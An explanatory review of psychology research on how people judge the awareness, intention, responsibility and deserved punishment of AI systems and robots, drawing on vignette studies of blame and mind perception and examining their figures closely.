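# How the public judges awareness and intention in AI systems and robots

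## What awareness and intention mean, and why blame depends on them

US adults who read about a harm that an AI system or robot caused tend to say the machine was barely aware of what it was doing, yet they hold it partly responsible and want it punished. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) found this among 3,315 people who judged stories set in medicine and war, in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*.

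The finding belongs to research on mind perception, the process by which people judge what mental capacities another being or thing has. This research records what ordinary people believe about machines, but it cannot settle whether any machine is aware. The beliefs matter because blame depends heavily on awareness and intention. Hardly anyone would judge a guest who smashes a vase during a seizure the same way as one who smashes it on purpose, even though the damage is the same. Criminal law draws similar distinctions by requiring mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge, for most serious crimes.

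### Did the robot know?

If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian on the pavement, people might ask whether it knew what it was doing. In everyday speech, that question combines four different things.

The robot may have information about the pedestrian, such as a camera image of a shape ahead and a stored figure for its distance. Even a car park barrier has information in this sense. Awareness of an action is more demanding, because it means knowing, while acting, what one is doing and what will follow from it. The robot would need some ongoing grasp that it is moving, that the shape is a person and that she will fall unless it stops. Subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, is different from both. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI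 systems could be conscious in this sense. A robot might track the pedestrian perfectly and feel nothing when it hits her. To intend her fall, the robot would have to be trying to make her fall, for example to clear its way to a doorway.

A person can be aware that an action will cause harm without intending that harm. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) gives the example of a dentist who knows that the treatment will hurt but does not intend the pain. A robot whose software predicted a collision, but which carried on because its grocery delivery was late, would also be aware of the harm without intending it, though it would have much less justification than the dentist.

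When people talk loosely about machines, it is harder to tell what they believe about them. Someone can say that a robot "wanted" to get past without holding any view about its inner life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) called this habit the intentional stance, which means predicting or explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Dennett thought that humans take this stance towards anything that seems to act rationally, because it helps them predict what the thing will do next.

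### Awareness defined by what it does

Engineers define "situation awareness" without reference to experience. The concept goes back to work by Endsley in 1988 and has three levels. The lowest is perception, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* illustrates with a pilot reading the altitude and heading. The second is comprehension, which means combining the readings into a picture of what is happening. The third is projection, which means extending that picture into the near future. The delivery robot could in principle do all three. It could register a shape, classify it as a pedestrian crossing from the left, and predict contact in two seconds.

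Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, extend the idea to all artificial systems. They define a system as aware to the extent that it can take in information, retain it and use it to reach a goal. They propose five provisional dimensions of awareness: spatial, temporal, metacognitive (monitoring one's own processing), agentive, and a minimal self-awareness that consists of tracking one's own physical state. The agentive dimension, which involves identifying one's own actions and adjusting them to what the surroundings allow, is closest to the question about the robot on the pavement. Awareness in this sense comes in degrees, and a machine can have a lot of it on one dimension and almost none on another. *AI Awareness* (2025) divides awareness into different categories, including a separate one for social awareness, but like *Just aware enough*, it treats awareness as something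 researchers can test and leaves the question of consciousness open.

Survey participants have not read this literature, so one may take "aware" to refer to sensors and another to an inner life. Meertens and colleagues note that even in discussions of living things, people sometimes use "awareness" and "consciousness" interchangeably. Someone who thinks awareness requires feeling could give a robot the lowest rating even if it passed every functional test. So when people deny that a machine was aware, it is often unclear whether they mean that it lacked the functional ability or the feeling.

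### What people mean by "intentionally"

Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe (1997) ran a series of experiments, described by Malle and Nelson, to find out what the everyday idea of intentional action contains. Participants first rated 20 behaviours from 0 ("not at all" intentional) to 7 ("completely"). About half of them received a definition of "intentional" beforehand, but it made no difference. Agreement was high (any two people's ratings correlated at 0.64 on average), which suggests that people already shared a concept of intentional action. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, by Chandrashekar, reports two preregistered replications, with 46 and 817 participants, that also found high agreement and no sign that the definition mattered.

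Malle and Knobe then asked 159 students what it means to say that somebody did something intentionally. Among those who offered more than synonyms, 51% mentioned an intention, such as a decision to act, 39% a belief about the act or its effects, 27% a desire for some outcome, and 23% awareness of the act while performing it. Nobody mentioned skill, but it also affected people's judgments. In one vignette, a short written story that participants read and then judge, a novice at darts hits the triple 20 on his first throw. Only 16% said that he hit it intentionally, but 55% said so about that first throw when the story had him hit the triple 20 again. In another story, a man flips a coin, wants it to land on tails, and gets tails. 76% said that he did this intentionally when he had the skill to control the coin, compared with 3% when he didn't.

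The resulting model has five parts. To form an intention, an agent needs a desire for an outcome and a belief that some action will lead to it. To act intentionally, the agent needs that intention, the skill to carry it out, and awareness of carrying it out. Each part is necessary, so an action that lacks any of them should not count as intentional. If the robot did not know it was knocking the woman over, it did not do so intentionally, even if it intended to reach the doorway.

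An experiment that Malle and Nelson report shows how much blame can depend on awareness and intention. Seventy-two students read about Joan Edmonds, who plans to annoy a colleague by ringing him at home at six in the morning. In one version she makes the call. In the other she dials her mother's number, and a switchboard error connects her to the colleague. Her plan and the colleague's annoyance are the same in both versions. Students blamed Edmonds about equally for the plan (5.3 and 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 7), but blame for the call itself dropped from 5.7 in the first version to 1.5 in the second. The switchboard error took away her control as well as her awareness, so the drop cannot be attributed to awareness alone.

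Awareness is the part of the model with the least support in these experiments. The coin story always implied that the man was aware of what he was doing, so it could not show what happens when awareness is missing. Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020) tested such cases in *Intentional action without knowledge*. In one of their stories, Andy, who makes 92% of his free throws, releases the ball just as lightning cuts the power. The ball goes in, but he can neither see nor hear whether it does. Across five such stories, participants agreed that the agent acted intentionally (a mean of 5.06 on a scale from 1 to 7) but denied that he was aware of succeeding (2.20). Stories about habit produced a milder version of the same result. When Suzy locks her front door while lost in thought, people still tend to say that she locked it intentionally.

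It is hard to say how far this weakens the argument about machines. Andy was clearly trying to sink the shot, and Suzy locks that door every morning, but a robot that knocks down a stranger has no comparable history of trying to do so. Still, some people may think a robot only follows routines. If they judge it as they judge Suzy, they could call its acts intentional while denying that it is aware.

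Whether people say someone acted "intentionally" also depends partly on whether the behaviour is morally good or bad, according to studies cited by Knobe and Burra in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*. People's use of "intention", in contrast, follows what they think was in the agent's mind. Vekony and colleagues cite an experiment by Lanteri (2009) about a chief executive who launches a product without knowing, or caring, what it will do to the environment. When the product did harm, 58% of participants said that he harmed the environment intentionally; when it did good, 7% said that he helped it intentionally. Lanteri did not ask whether participants thought the executive knew, so the case is suggestive at best. Still, an injury caused by a machine is a bad outcome, like the environmental harm in this experiment.

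### Two routes to blame

Blame is a judgement that an agent is at fault for something bad. It differs from judging that the act was wrong, or that the agent was its cause. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, add that blame needs grounds: people may call an act "just wrong" and leave it there, but anyone who blames a person has to be able to say why. Their path model of blame sets out where the grounds come from. On the pavement it would run like this:

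1. An onlooker notices that something has happened that should not have. The pedestrian is on the ground.
2. The onlooker works out whether an agent caused it. If a gust of wind tipped a parked robot onto her, there may be nobody to blame.
3. If an agent did cause it, the onlooker judges whether the agent did so intentionally.
4. If the answer is yes, reasons come next. Pushing her out of the path of a lorry earns little blame, and pushing her aside to save ten seconds earns a lot.
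5. If the answer is no, the onlooker considers whether the agent should have prevented the fall (obligation) and whether it could have (capacity). Capacity includes being able to foresee the fall as well as being physically able to stop it.

An agent that was unaware of what it was doing can still be blamed at the last step, because blame there depends more on what the agent could have noticed than on what it did notice. A husband who forgets his wife's birthday doesn't do so intentionally, but he can be blamed for not having the date on his mind because he should have remembered it and could have. Similarly, someone might think that a pavement robot ought to give way to pedestrians, and that this one had sensors able to detect the woman and brakes able to stop in time. That person can blame the robot without contradiction while denying that it was aware of hitting her or intended to. If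 a stack of crates had hidden the woman until the last half-metre, the robot could not have avoided her, and most of the blame should go away.

Malle and colleagues found that people look for information in roughly this order. Participants who read about a bad event and could ask questions first asked mainly about causes. Once they knew that an agent was involved, they asked mainly about intention, and then, if the act was intentional, about reasons. The order held even when participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information offered. People follow this order by default but skip steps when the facts are obvious. Older theories also allow for blame without intention. In Weiner's (1995) model, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises it, people ask whether the cause lay in the person or the situation, then whether the person could control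 it, then whether there were mitigating circumstances.

There is some evidence that the unintentional route predicts blame for harms that involve AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, gave 199 US participants stories about accidental harm from generative AI, asked yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, obligation and capacity, and had them divide up the fault. Among parties that had caused harm unintentionally, one that met more of the two conditions, obligation and capacity, received at least as much fault as one that met fewer in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But parties with identical answers received shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, so the model is much better at predicting who gets more fault than how much. The test covered the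 victim, the user and the company that deployed the system, but not the AI system itself.

That omission matters because the path model applies only to agents with certain abilities. According to Malle and colleagues, a target of blame must be able to understand and remember norms and to intentionally adjust its behaviour to them. People do not blame infants, who lack these abilities. On this theory, somebody who thinks that a robot cannot understand "give way to pedestrians" should not blame the robot and should consider its operator instead. Blaming the robot would mean crediting it with at least a little of the mind that people seem to deny it when they rate its awareness. People do seem to judge different kinds of agent differently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which ratings of cause, blame and foreseeability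 shifted with the agent's intention, its degree of autonomy, and whether it was a human or an AI.

People may answer a question about "responsibility" without considering awareness or intention. Malle and colleagues leave the word out of their model because researchers and participants have used it to mean causing something, having a duty, acting intentionally or deserving blame. Some of the people who told Lima and colleagues that a robot was partly responsible may have meant only that it caused the harm.

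### How to read a vignette study

Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from vignettes. Lima and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to read one story about an AI program, a robot or a human, described as either supervised or completely autonomous. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, interest in technology and everything else. If people who read about a robot answer differently from those who read about a human, the type of agent is the likely reason.

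Participants then answer on a rating scale, and the researchers average the numbers. On a four-point scale, Lima and colleagues report a mean awareness of 0.54 for machines, which they describe as "only slightly aware", with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) of 0.88. If the answers are scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, those two figures are possible only if between 63% and 73% of the answers were zero. Most participants therefore saw no awareness at all, and the average was above zero because a minority saw some, in a few cases a good deal. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked about pain and pleasure in the AI systems that participants use themselves, where 66% answered zero to both questions.

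Even a rating of zero is ambiguous. It may come from someone who decided that the robot was unaware, or from someone who finds the question meaningless for a machine and picks the lowest number because no other answer fits better. The answer options also affect the results. When researchers asked people to classify Malle and Knobe's 20 behaviours as either intentional or not, opinion was divided on 7 of them, although people had agreed in their ratings that those 7 fell somewhere in the middle. A low score is most informative when compared with another score from the same study. The human agents in the stories used by Lima and colleagues scored only 1.92 for awareness, well short of the top of the scale.

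Participants do not always accept the facts stated in a story. Vekony and colleagues wrote that Suzy was "completely unaware" of locking her door, and were surprised when quite a few participants did not disagree that she was aware of it. Stories about machines leave even more for the reader to fill in. Lima and colleagues did not describe what their robots looked like, so each participant judged whatever robot they imagined.

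## When people are asked whether a machine was aware of its offence

Lima and colleagues left participants to decide what had been going on inside the robot they imagined. The medical and military stories described offences for which a human would normally be liable. Participants rated how responsible the offender (an AI program, robot or human) was, how much punishment it deserved, and how aware it was of the consequences. The scale was "not at all" (0), "little" (1), "some" (2) and "much" (3), according to the preprint of their article.

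The 3,315 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most were between 25 and 49, two-thirds had been to college or university, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 47% to 28%. In February 2020 the researchers asked the same questions of 244 people recruited through another platform, Prolific, to match the US population in sex, age and ethnicity. Their ratings of machines did not differ significantly from those of the larger group, though a sample of that size could easily miss a small difference.

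### How far the denial of awareness carries over

Participants rated machines below humans on all three questions, but the gap was much wider for awareness than for the other two.

| Rating (0 to 3) | Machines, mean (SD) | Humans, mean (SD) | Gap in standard deviations | Participants who gave machines a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 0.54 (0.88) | 1.92 (1.00) | about 1.5 | 66.4% |
| Responsibility | 1.48 (1.16) | 2.34 (0.83) | about 0.85 | 27.4% |
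| Punishment | 1.42 (1.28) | 2.41 (0.82) | about 0.9 | 38.7% |

Dividing each gap by the typical spread of the answers makes the three comparable. (The effect sizes in the published article are a poor guide, because those for awareness and punishment do not follow from the F statistics beside them. The F statistics in the preprint, 940 for awareness, 325 for punishment and 292 for responsibility, do fit the means.)

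People attributed 28% as much awareness to machines as to humans, but assigned machines 63% as much responsibility and 59% as much punishment. If responsibility were proportional to awareness, machines would have averaged about 0.66 for responsibility, less than half their actual average.

Participants were sharply split, so the average of 1.42 describes the views of very few of them. About as many gave machines no responsibility (27.4%) as gave them the maximum (27%). For punishment, 38.7% chose zero and 31.3% chose the maximum, and the smaller sample divided similarly (44% and 31%).

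Two-thirds of participants saw no awareness and 61.3% wanted at least a little punishment, so at least 28% wanted to punish a machine they considered completely unaware. By the same arithmetic, at least 39% held a machine responsible to some degree while rating it completely unaware. But based on the published figures, the 31.3% who wanted the maximum punishment could all belong to the third of participants who saw some awareness. A strong desire to punish a machine seen as completely unaware may therefore be less common than the averages suggest.

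Lima and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another runs through a third. The analysis compared AI programs with robots and left out humans, so it cannot show whether people hold machines less responsible than humans because they think machines are less aware. Participants rated robots slightly less aware than AI programs (by 0.18 points) and slightly less responsible (by 0.19). The researchers attributed part of the difference in responsibility to the difference in awareness, with a coefficient of −0.04 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to −0.02. For punishment, the coefficient was −0.05. They call that mediation "complete", but there was hardly any difference in punishment to explain (0.05 points, not statistically significant).

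The analysis suggests a modest link among people judging machines, with those who saw more awareness tending to assign more responsibility and punishment. The causal direction is uncertain, because people who already wanted to hold the robot responsible might have rated its awareness higher to match.

### The people behind the machine

Participants also rated the machine's manufacturer, owner, programmer and supervisor on the same scales. They considered all four far more aware of the machine's offence than the machine was, by 0.90 to 1.05 points. Adding those differences to the machine's average puts the four at roughly 1.4 to 1.6, not very far below a human who commits the offence in person. The machine's responsibility rating, however, was only 0.17 to 0.29 points lower than theirs. Most people thought the machine had no awareness at all, but participants held it nearly as responsible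 as its manufacturer.

Participants judged the manufacturer to be more aware than the robot, although the robot was on the battlefield and the manufacturer was nowhere near it. They may have been thinking of foresight, since a company can know in advance what its products might do. They may also have felt that only people can be aware of consequences, however much information a machine has. If so, the robot's low score reflects a view about machines in general, and the details of the offence would do little to change it.

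Responsibility was much more concentrated when the offender was human. Participants assigned far more responsibility, awareness and punishment to the offender than to the supervisor or the employer. They held an AI program more responsible for its own offence than they held an employer responsible for a human's offence.

Autonomy had a small effect, accounting for about 1% of the variation in how people rated the offender. Participants rated completely autonomous machines and humans as more aware, more responsible and more deserving of punishment than supervised ones. If a machine was supervised, they rated its supervisor higher on all three and the other people involved lower. There was no significant evidence that autonomy changed the gap in ratings between machines and humans.

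In the preprint, Lima and colleagues explain the responsibility ratings using the psychologist Fiery Cushman's (2008) argument that people judge punishment by considering first who caused the harm, then what that agent had in mind. People could hold a machine responsible just for causing the harm, but the survey had no separate question about causation to test this.

### What people think punishment would do

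Before they read the story, participants who would judge a machine answered general questions on a scale from −2 to 2. They opposed letting machines hold assets (an average of −0.96), which a machine would need in order to pay compensation. They also opposed giving machines physical independence (−0.55), although only 224 people answered that question. They doubted that punishment would deter a machine (−0.75) or that a machine could suffer in the way retribution requires (−0.89). But they thought a machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55).

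Participants seem not to have used "punish" simply to mean "correct", as in having an engineer retrain the robot, because belief that machines can learn from their mistakes had no relation to the amount of punishment they chose (−0.02). Those who wanted more punishment tended to have more faith in deterrence (0.34) and retribution (0.28), and were slightly more willing to grant physical independence (0.21) and assets (0.11). These links are weak, and even beliefs about deterrence, the best predictor, account for only about 12% of the variation in punishment. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to punish a machine to teach other people that the act was wrong, but they did not test this.

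The questionnaire itself probably did not produce the contradiction. Participants who had just said that punishing a machine achieves nothing should then have asked for little punishment if they wanted to be consistent, which would have hidden the contradiction.

The order of the questions is a bigger problem for the comparison with humans. Participants who read about a human went straight to the story, whereas those who judged a machine first answered questions such as whether machines can suffer or own property. These extra questions may have lowered the awareness ratings for machines, and there is no way to tell by how much.

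### Slightly aware or moderately aware?

Participants in an earlier experiment seem to have attributed more awareness to AI. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven real incidents from the news. In one, an AI system judging a human beauty contest chose mostly light-skinned winners. Some participants read a version in which the violation happened and others a version in which it did not, and some also received information about the AI's algorithm. Participants attributed "moderate" awareness, intentionality and responsibility to the AI for the violation.

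The stories may explain part of the difference. Even among participants who read that the violation had happened, only 43.5% were sure that anything immoral had occurred. To be aware of the consequences of a medical or military offence, a machine would have to understand that somebody could suffer or die. Being aware of picking light-skinned contestants may seem to require less understanding, particularly to someone who is not sure that picking them was wrong.

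"Slightly" and "moderately" are the researchers' descriptions of average ratings, so the scales matter too. Lima and colleagues call machines "moderately responsible" based on an average of 1.48, almost exactly halfway up their scale. The scale had no middle answer, so undecided participants had to choose one above or below the midpoint.

Shank and DeSanti varied the outcome and the information about the algorithm, but the perpetrator was an AI in every version. This also makes the "moderate" awareness rating hard to interpret, because people might have given a human judge the same rating or the maximum.

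*Kesan Identiti Pelaku (Manusia atau AI) dan Sikap terhadap AI* (Abd Ghaffar@Mohd Zain and Khairudin, 2024) reports a small Malaysian experiment in which 50 undergraduates judged ten wrongs by AI systems and ten by humans. The AI stories came from real incidents that US participants had reported to other researchers, and the human versions changed as little as possible. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), with 3 marked "neutral", the students rated the AI systems' awareness at 2.19 on average and the humans' at 3.17.

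An average of 2.19 is 30% of the way up that scale, compared with 18% for the machines in the US study. Either "slight" or "moderate" could describe that level, so the two US results may not conflict very much. The pattern across questions is more informative. Awareness again showed the widest gap between AI and humans, at about 0.7 standard deviations, followed by intention and responsibility (about 0.6 each), blame (0.5) and wrongness (a little under 0.4). The researchers also looked for the ratings that best distinguished AI stories from human ones, and awareness ranked first.

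This evidence offers only limited support. Forty-four of the 50 students were women, all came from one university, and the analysis treated about 1,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The study's Malay word for awareness, *kesedaran*, can also mean consciousness, so some students may have been answering a question about inner experience.

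### Intention without much awareness

The Malaysian students rated the AI systems higher on intention (2.68) than on awareness (2.19). In Malle and Knobe's model, people act intentionally only if they are aware of what they are doing, so one would expect awareness to be rated at least as high as intention. But the students also rated humans higher on intention (3.51) than on awareness (3.17), so this pattern may have more to do with the two questions than with beliefs about machines.

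Participants in a larger experiment also attributed a fair amount of intention to machines. For *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, Maninger and Shank (2022) took short stories about people behaving badly and replaced the wrongdoers with machines. In one, a weight-loss kiosk tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans. In another, a morgue robot leaves its spare battery charging on top of a dead body. For their second experiment, they wrote human versions of these stories, keeping the other details as similar as they could. Each of the 281 participants judged six stories, in which the perpetrators were either all humans or all machines.

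Participants described 44.2% of the machines' acts as intentional, compared with 81.7% of the humans'. The answer options probably raised the machines' percentage, which seems surprisingly high next to an awareness rating of 0.54 out of 3. Participants had to choose between two kinds of intentional act and two kinds of unintentional act, and could not answer that the question made no sense for a kiosk. "Unintentional" suggests an accident, and a kiosk that comments on a customer's figure has presumably not malfunctioned, so someone who thinks it has no mind might still choose "intentional" as the less misleading answer.

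The wording of one pair of stories may also have widened the gap. The human referee "intentionally" makes bad calls that help a favoured team, but the robot referee's story leaves out that word. This is one pair among many, so it cannot account for a difference of 37 percentage points.

### Do people blame machines less than humans?

In Maninger and Shank's second experiment, participants judged the machines' acts almost as wrong as the humans' (3.41 and 3.56 on a scale from 1 to 5) but blamed the machines much less (2.34 and 3.88). They seem to have found it easy to say that something bad had happened without finding the machine at fault.

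Participants were less likely to judge some acts wrong when a machine performed them. In the stories about disrespect for authority, such as turning up the television while somebody talks about his military service, 39% saw nothing wrong when a machine did it, compared with 18% when a human did. Perhaps this is because a smart speaker has no place in a hierarchy, and so has nobody it ought to defer to.

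Most of the difference in blame disappeared when Maninger and Shank took account of the participants' other judgements: whether the act was intentional, whether there was a good reason for it, how wrong it was, and whether the agent could have changed the outcome or had a responsibility to do so. The gap fell from about one standard deviation to about 0.15, according to a rough calculation from their statistics. The ability to change the outcome predicted blame best, and participants rated machines far lower on it than humans (2.01 versus 3.60 on a four-point scale).

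This comes closer than the mediation analysis by Lima and colleagues to explaining why people judge machines and humans differently. But it concerns intention and ability, and the study did not measure awareness. Participants also gave all their ratings in one sitting, so blame could have influenced the judgements of intention and ability that seem to explain it.

After the same adjustment, participants blamed machines slightly more than humans for unfairness and slightly less for betrayal, with no clear difference for the other four kinds of wrong. Maninger and Shank conclude that machines receive a fuller share of blame when they directly harm someone. This applies only when the machines and humans being compared have similar ratings for ability, intention and the other rated qualities. Before the adjustment, participants blamed machines less than humans for harm too.

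Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, adapted real encounters with AI systems into nearly identical stories about humans. Participants again judged the humans more harshly, rating them as more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy. When explaining their judgments, participants often described the AI as programmed and therefore unintentional, while they tended to see the human as either fully responsible or as someone who had made a mistake. In a second study, showing participants the contrasting story alongside the one they were rating made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that people rate machines low only when they have a human to compare them with.

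*Who's to Blame?*, by contrast, reports that people treated humans and machines equally. Across three studies with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) described a human and a machine that acted independently and both contributed to a harmful outcome. The settings included automated driving, medicine and military decisions. An agent that broke a norm attracted more blame than one that followed it, and this effect was no smaller for machines than for humans. In the third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine.

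Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they perceive as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans. Autonomy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lima and colleagues found much the same gap between machines and humans when both were completely autonomous. Which norm was violated may matter more. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a car whose driver had right of way, a reader can see who was at fault without considering what either was aware of. A kiosk that insults a customer is different, because an insult is blameworthy largely for the spite behind it, and people may not believe that a kiosk has any.

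Earlier research by Awad and colleagues (2020), cited by Abd Ghaffar@Mohd Zain and Khairudin, found that when a human driver and an automated car shared control, people tended to blame the driver more than the car. In those cases one party could be expected to correct the other, unlike in cases where the two acted independently.

The gap may reverse for some acts. Hidalgo, in *How Humans Judge Machines*, randomly assigned 5,904 people to judge either human or machine versions of a set of stories. His Scientific American article, *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, describes a model of how the parts of these moral judgements fit together. The results for humans and machines did not differ by a constant amount, as they would have if people simply favoured humans. People judged machines more by consequences and humans more by their intentions. *Why people judge humans differently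 from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) describes the same difference as already well known.

If that is right, a machine should come off better than a human when the human version involves obvious malice, and worse when a human could plead good intentions or an honest mistake. Most of the stories that Maninger and Shank used show somebody being rude, biased or disloyal, which would favour the machine. Research in China also found that the direction varies. *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* (Hedrih, 2023) reports that participants rated an AI's decisions as more immoral than the same decisions by humans in some situations but not in others. However, judging a decision immoral is not the same as blaming whoever made it, and Maninger and Shank's results show how much the two judgements can differ.

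People seem to blame machines less than humans for acts that look deliberate or spiteful in a human. For plain breaches of a rule, the best current evidence is that they blame machines and humans about equally. The evidence that they judge machines more harshly for accidents is weaker and comes mainly from ratings of how wrong an act was.

### Answers from before chatbots

The main US evidence on awareness was published before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Shank and DeSanti published in 2018, and Lima and colleagues collected their smaller sample in February 2020 and published the main study in 2021. Few of their participants can have used a system that explains in fluent sentences what it is doing and why. Today's AI agents can also carry out long tasks and report on them afterwards, which might make it harder to deny that they understand what they are doing. But people who see a chatbot make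 confident mistakes every day could become more sceptical that it understands anything.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the question with the US public. Meier and colleagues report judgements of blame and causation, which do not show whether people thought the machine was aware. The Malaysian experiment came after ChatGPT, but its stories are based on incidents reported by 2020, when an AI system was more likely to be a voice assistant that misheard its owner than one that could hold a conversation. The average of 0.54 is therefore best read as what US adults thought around 2020 about machines they mostly had to imagine. The finding that the gap is wider for awareness than for responsibility may be more durable, since the Malaysian experiment also found this with different stories and a different scale.

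## Theories of why people withhold awareness from machines

A full explanation of the awareness ratings has to cover both why people doubt that a machine knows what it is doing and why this doubt only slightly reduces how responsible they hold it. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several theories. Most began as accounts of how people think about minds in general and hardly mention awareness of an action, so applying them to it takes some inference.

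### A robot between a chimpanzee and a child

The most influential theory is that people judge minds on two separate scales. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports an online survey about 13 characters, including a baby, an adult man and woman, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each version of the survey asked one question about all 78 possible pairs of characters, such as which of the two is more capable of feeling pain. Eighteen questions were about mental capacities and six were about personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents completed 2,399 surveys, roughly 100 for each question.

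The researchers averaged the answers and found that two scales could account for all 18 capacities. Experience, the perceived capacity to sense and feel, included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency, the perceived capacity to plan, act and control oneself, also included memory and telling right from wrong. God scored high on agency and low on experience. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), Kismet scored between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, but about the same as a dead person on experience.

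Respondents also judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death, and which it would be more painful to harm. Deserved punishment correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22), while reluctance to harm correlated much more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues concluded that agency is linked to responsibility, and experience to rights and protection.

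This could explain why people punish machines that they consider unaware. If punishment depends on agency, and people grant machines a fair amount of agency, they should want a fair amount of punishment even for a machine that feels nothing. The evidence is weaker than the size of the survey suggests, because the correlations compare only 13 characters. The true value of the 0.82 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94. Gray and colleagues reprint the survey's description of Kismet, which said that the robot perceives people's social signals and "delivers his own signals back". This may have raised Kismet's agency score, because communication and recognising emotions both count towards agency.

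### Where awareness fits

Awareness does not belong clearly to either the experience scale or the agency scale. The closest item in Gray and colleagues' survey was "consciousness", described as being capable of "having experiences and being aware of things". Ratings of consciousness correlated at 0.71 with experience and 0.69 with agency, so each scale accounts for about half of the variation in those ratings. Hunger, by comparison, correlated at 0.97 with experience and 0.15 with agency. Because the description of consciousness combined two ideas, some respondents may have thought about feeling and others about noticing.

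The theory therefore makes no firm prediction about a machine's awareness. If awareness depends equally on agency and experience, a robot's awareness rating should fall between its moderate score for agency and its very low score for experience. But knowing what one is doing sounds much more like agency, which would make the awareness ratings that Lima and colleagues found surprisingly low.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) questioned the two scales themselves in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*. They point out that each respondent in the original survey considered only one capacity, so the survey could show how people tell a frog from a robot, but not which capacities they think go together. They therefore asked each participant to rate a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities, and later extended the study to 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human. The capacities fell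 into three groups, which they named body (hunger, pain, fear), heart (pride, guilt, telling right from wrong) and mind (remembering, seeing, communicating, working towards a goal).

The original finding still holds in a narrower form despite this criticism. When Weisman and colleagues repeated the 2007 survey with 248 new participants, they found the same two scales, agency and experience. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* also reports that several research programmes independently found a similar pair. People may use these two scales to compare kinds of beings, and a finer division when they think about what a single being can do.

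In the first study by Weisman and colleagues, "being conscious" belonged mainly with the body (0.71, against 0.36 for heart and 0.12 for mind), whereas "having intentions" was spread more evenly across all three. Participants readily accepted that a robot could see things and sense temperatures, but not that it had free will or could tell right from wrong. If people think of consciousness as something that comes with a living body, better cameras and planning may do little to persuade them that a robot is conscious.

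People seem to judge knowing differently from being conscious. *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) also found three groups of capacities, but divided them into affect, moral and mental regulation (such as deliberating, choosing and having values), and "reality interaction". The last group included knowing, along with perceiving, remembering and communicating. Participants in the other study readily attributed similar abilities to a robot. So people may rate a robot as more "aware" if they take the word to mean "knowing" than if they take it to mean "conscious".

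The number of groups also depends on the question people are asked. When Malle asked which capacities they would want a robot to have, their answers formed five groups, because positive feelings separated from negative ones, and moral thinking from social understanding. Ladak and colleagues also list a one-dimensional model, in which things have more or less mind. The 2007 data give it some support, since a single scale accounted for 88% of the variation and a second added only 8%. But one scale cannot easily explain how a robot could score higher than a chimpanzee on agency and barely as high as a corpse on experience. Ladak and colleagues found that separate measures of agency and experience fitted their 2025 data better than a single measure. People still saw more agency than experience in AI systems.

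### Does a missing mind explain the distrust of machines?

If a machine's apparent lack of mind shapes moral judgements, it should affect whether people want machines to make moral decisions. Bigman and Gray tested this in nine studies, reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). In the first, participants rated how acceptable it was for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program.

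Later studies also measured how much agency and experience participants saw in the decision-maker, and used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap each perception accounted for. The table gives the results in points on the five-point scale.

| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap through agency | Gap through experience | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
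| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32 (not significant) |
| Failed drone strike that kills children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 (not significant) |

Perceived agency and experience each accounted for part of the gap every time, but their shares varied widely. For parole, agency accounted for about half of the gap and experience for a ninth. For the drone strike, experience accounted for two-thirds. The surgery and drone stories also described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which could have led participants to rate its experience low. Bigman and Gray repeated the drone study without that description, and participants still rated the machine's experience at 1.08, barely above the minimum of 1. Perceived agency and experience again accounted for most of the gap.

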